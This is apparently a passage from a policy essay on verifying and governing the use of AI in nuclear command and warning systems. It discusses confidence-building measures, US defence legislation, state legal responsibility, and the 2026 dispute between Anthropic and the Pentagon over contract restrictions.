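This reasoning assumes that a government understands its own risk. A leader who overestimates the software will think the shortcut is safe. Another difficulty with the row on testing is that the people who would break the rule are not the ones who would be held responsible for a war. A programme manager who skips a test to meet a deadline puts the whole country at risk. Foreign inspectors would struggle to catch that manager, but the manager's own government could do so without revealing secrets.

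### What outsiders could establish

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a study sponsored by the US State Department, sorts confidence-building measures into four groups: promises to renounce or limit certain uses, shared standards, training for officials, and better communications. The study also describes considerable obstacles to full arms control for AI. Confidence-building measures require less of states than arms control would, but they also provide less proof of compliance.

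| Method | What it could establish | What it could not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public doctrine | What a government has promised | What its software does |
| Annual declaration | Whether a state reported, and what it put on record | Whether the record is true |
| Exchange of test methods | Whether its testers know what to look for | Whether they ran the tests, or the results |
| Visit or demonstration | That a crew could do a task that day on that equipment | That the same software is on duty the next day |
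| Crisis hotline | That the line works and someone answers | Whether the answer is true |
| Monitoring body | Who is late, and which statements conflict | Anything that states keep from it |

Statements of doctrine and declarations are easy to make, and their main value is that later evidence can prove them false. If a state declared that it used no AI in its warning system and a newspaper then found some there, the declaration would be shown to be false, whereas a state that had never mentioned the subject would have broken no promise. Outsiders could also compare each declaration with the previous one, and with budgets, contracts and testimony to parliament. Those sources are plentiful for the United States and almost non-existent for North Korea. The monitoring body should publish the names of states that have reported, which the Hague Code's members do not do.

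States can exchange test methods without exchanging data. For example, two governments could agree on how to measure the rate at which two warning sources err together, including the number of trials and the kinds of error to plant, and keep the results to themselves. Officials could start from testing methods that AI companies have already published. The exchange should stay general, because a list of specific test cases would reveal what a military worries about. If the Soviet Union had shared a test for sunlight reflected off high clouds in 1983, American planners could have learned where its new satellites were weak.

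A government could also seal its test record by running it through a program that produces a short digital fingerprint and depositing only the fingerprint with the monitoring body. If the government opened the record after an accident, the monitoring body could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had rewritten it, but not whether the original was honest. Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected state check what inspectors have collected. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks of unrelated information in six narrow tasks, but whether the approach would work against a hostile state is still unknown.

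Technical work can begin before governments agree on anything. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of development and testing, which could start with unofficial exercises.

Visits raise the problem of spying again. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a state that must reveal where its bases are to prove that they hold no banned weapon, which also gives its rival a list of targets. A visit to a working warning centre would expose staffing, procedures and displays. A visit to a training centre that uses invented attack data would be safer. Visitors could choose when someone switches off the AI, then time how long the officers take to assess the warning without it. They would learn a good deal about the crew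 without learning much about the software. The host could still send its best crew, so the visit would show that the state can work without AI, but not that it usually practises doing so.

Crawford's Rule 10 recommends a secure hotline such as CATALINK, a project that the Institute for Security and Technology describes in Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* (2026) as a "resilient global communications system". Crawford wants the hotline to be open source, which would let each government search the code for hidden weaknesses before relying on it. She sees the hotline as a backup in case existing systems fail in a crisis.

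A hotline can help check compliance only when combined with other evidence. If a government reports that a software fault has put its bombers on alert, the message could be true or cover for an attack. The other side would have to watch whether the bombers stand down. Routine test calls would at least show that the line works, and the monitoring body could record how long each state takes to answer.

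Under Crawford's Rule 15, that body must ensure that states respect both the legal obligations and the recommended practices in her code. She does not specify its members, powers or budget. To oversee the legal obligations, the body would have to judge whether a nuclear threat breached the UN Charter, and no nuclear-armed state would let a small secretariat do that. The body should therefore deal only with the recommended practices.

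Even there, the body should decide questions of fact and leave accusations to governments. Its staff could announce that a declaration was three months late, or that a state had reported no AI in its early-warning systems although its own commander had told parliament they used it. They could also receive incident reports in confidence and circulate the technical lessons without naming the country. The body would make false declarations riskier, but it could not find a forbidden program that nobody had mentioned.

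### American law on AI and nuclear launch

National auditors can see information that foreign inspectors cannot, because they have security clearances and work for the state they audit. That removes most of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, but other governments then have to trust the auditors' word. The auditors also need national rules to apply, and the United States has begun to put some into law.

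*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI laws, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, describes the section as ensuring that final authorisation stays under human control.

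The wording is weaker than that. It requires human action in executing the president's decision, which comes after the decision is made. It assumes that the president decides, but does not protect the information he bases the decision on. It also defines no terms, requires no reports and sets no penalty. An auditor could use it to question a system that sent launch orders without a human crew, but would have little basis for questioning one that gave the president a misleading summary.

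The defence act for 2026 added a framework for assessing AI models and a steering committee on the future of AI, as LawAI describes, but these provisions cover military AI in general. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* describes a separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin with the same aim.

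The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to extend the ban on AI to nuclear targeting. Like Crawford's Rule 14, its draft would therefore ban AI from making the launch decision but not from advising on it. The draft goes further than Crawford's code in other ways. It would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous systems work under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the new duty might have little effect in practice.

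The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon. It would tell the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the directive does not define this phrase and that the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump had ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June.

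Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* that by October the full House had passed its version of the act, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released a final version on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on the testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Negotiators from the two chambers often drop committee proposals, so the Senate committee's launch ban will be law only if a signed act contains it.

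Congress can enforce compliance more effectively through funding than through statements of policy. It could refuse to fund any AI system in NC3 until an independent official had certified the tests. Auditors can track spending more easily than they can judge software, and losing next year's budget directly affects the programme manager. Auditors who can enter the building also have a far higher than 5 per cent chance of detecting a violation.

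National oversight works best in countries where legislators can question generals, so a charter that relied on it would constrain the United States, Britain, France and India more than China, Russia or North Korea. American officials would complain about that, with some reason. But most of the oversight concerns safeguards that a state needs for its own safety, so a government that avoids it gains less than it appears to.

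### Lawyers and state responsibility

Military lawyers could prevent some breaches. A lawyer who reviewed strike plans in advance, as Crawford recommends, could refuse to approve a plan until planners had shown which parts AI produced and who had checked them. Because the lawyer serves in the same chain of command as the planners, he or she would need the right to take an objection to someone outside it.

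Crawford adds that commanders can be criminally responsible if they order an unlawful attack or fail to prevent one by their subordinates. This liability gives an officer a personal reason to ask how a target got onto a list. It protects much less against honest mistakes, because a commander who believed a false warning may have committed no crime.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for acts that breach its international obligations, even if its officers exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions. A government could not avoid responsibility by blaming its software, because people acting for the state chose to install it. The state would have to end the breach, not repeat it and make reparation. These duties would be far from adequate after a nuclear strike, but they make more sense for a lesser accident, such as the cruise missile that India fired into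 Pakistan by mistake in 2022.

Crawford suggests that breaches of her code may give rise to such claims, but her AI provisions are only recommended practice. They could still support a claim indirectly. States must take reasonable steps to prevent or minimise harm to others, and lawyers judge those steps by what a "reasonable" government would do. Crawford infers from this duty that states must reduce the risk of an accidental launch, and perhaps warn the target if one occurs. If most nuclear-armed states tested their AI as a charter recommended, a state that had skipped the tests would find it harder to call its conduct reasonable.

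The injured state would still need a court with jurisdiction, and nuclear-armed states are unlikely to grant it in a case about their command systems. The legal argument would matter more before any injury occurs, when a ministry's lawyers warn that a shortcut could leave the state liable.

### Suppliers and the dispute over Anthropic

An AI company can write restrictions into its contracts and refuse to sell to a customer that rejects them. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in early 2026 the Pentagon pressed four leading American developers to allow military use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to give up two restrictions. Fortune's *In its fight with the Pentagon Anthropic confronts one of the biggest* (2026) describes them as bans on mass surveillance and on lethal autonomous weapons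 that attack without human intervention.

Neither restriction was about nuclear command, and a nuclear attack came up in the talks only as a hypothetical. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. A defence official claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false". *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to the company, every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

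Accounts of the exchange differ even on its date. Albergotti places it in early December, and the Inquirer in January. Both describe a question about intercepting missiles, not launching them. During the dispute, the Pentagon repeated that a human would be in the loop for every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and said it was not considering any policy to hand that decision to AI. The exchange is still relevant to NC3 because missile defence and nuclear warning can rely on the same sensors. The ban on autonomous weapons would also presumably have covered an automated retaliation system.

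The dispute shows how little a supplier can enforce alone. The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Liang calls the Pentagon's steps in February and March "unprecedented coercive actions". A restriction that only one company insists on mostly determines which company gets the contract. The military had another supplier because Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work.

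A supplier may also not know how a customer uses its product. After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, what role the model had played. Palantir told the Pentagon about the question, which added to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, though Anthropic denied having expressed concern. If a company has to ask a contractor how its model was used in a widely reported raid, it is unlikely to learn how the model is used in a nuclear warning centre.

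Michael's main objection was that the government, not individual companies, should have the final say on military use. This is convincing for nuclear forces. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, a company can change its terms or owners, and an enemy might pressure the company's staff. A general would be right not to install a warning system that its supplier might withdraw during an attack.

The objection does not oblige a company to sell, however. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the Pentagon should cancel the contract if it disliked the terms. The objection also does not make a supplier's technical warnings improper. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A government should want to hear such a warning before it buys.

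Albergotti cites a better answer from the legal publication Lawfare, which argued that Congress should set these rules, not a defence secretary and a company's chief executive. A statute would also make the disputed contract wording less dangerous. If Congress banned AI from launch decisions, "all lawful purposes" would exclude that use for every supplier, including those that asked for no restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the quarrel to the Senate committee's draft, so the quarrel may have helped to prompt such legislation.

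Suppliers would then have the narrower job of providing information, which could include disclosing what they have not tested as well as reporting faults. A charter could require states to put this term in their contracts: "The supplier shall list the uses for which it has not tested its product. The state shall not put the product to a listed use in NC3 until its own independent testers have approved that use." Engineers who found that a military was ignoring the list could not lawfully tell the press, so they would need a way to report it to someone with a security clearance, such as an inspector general.
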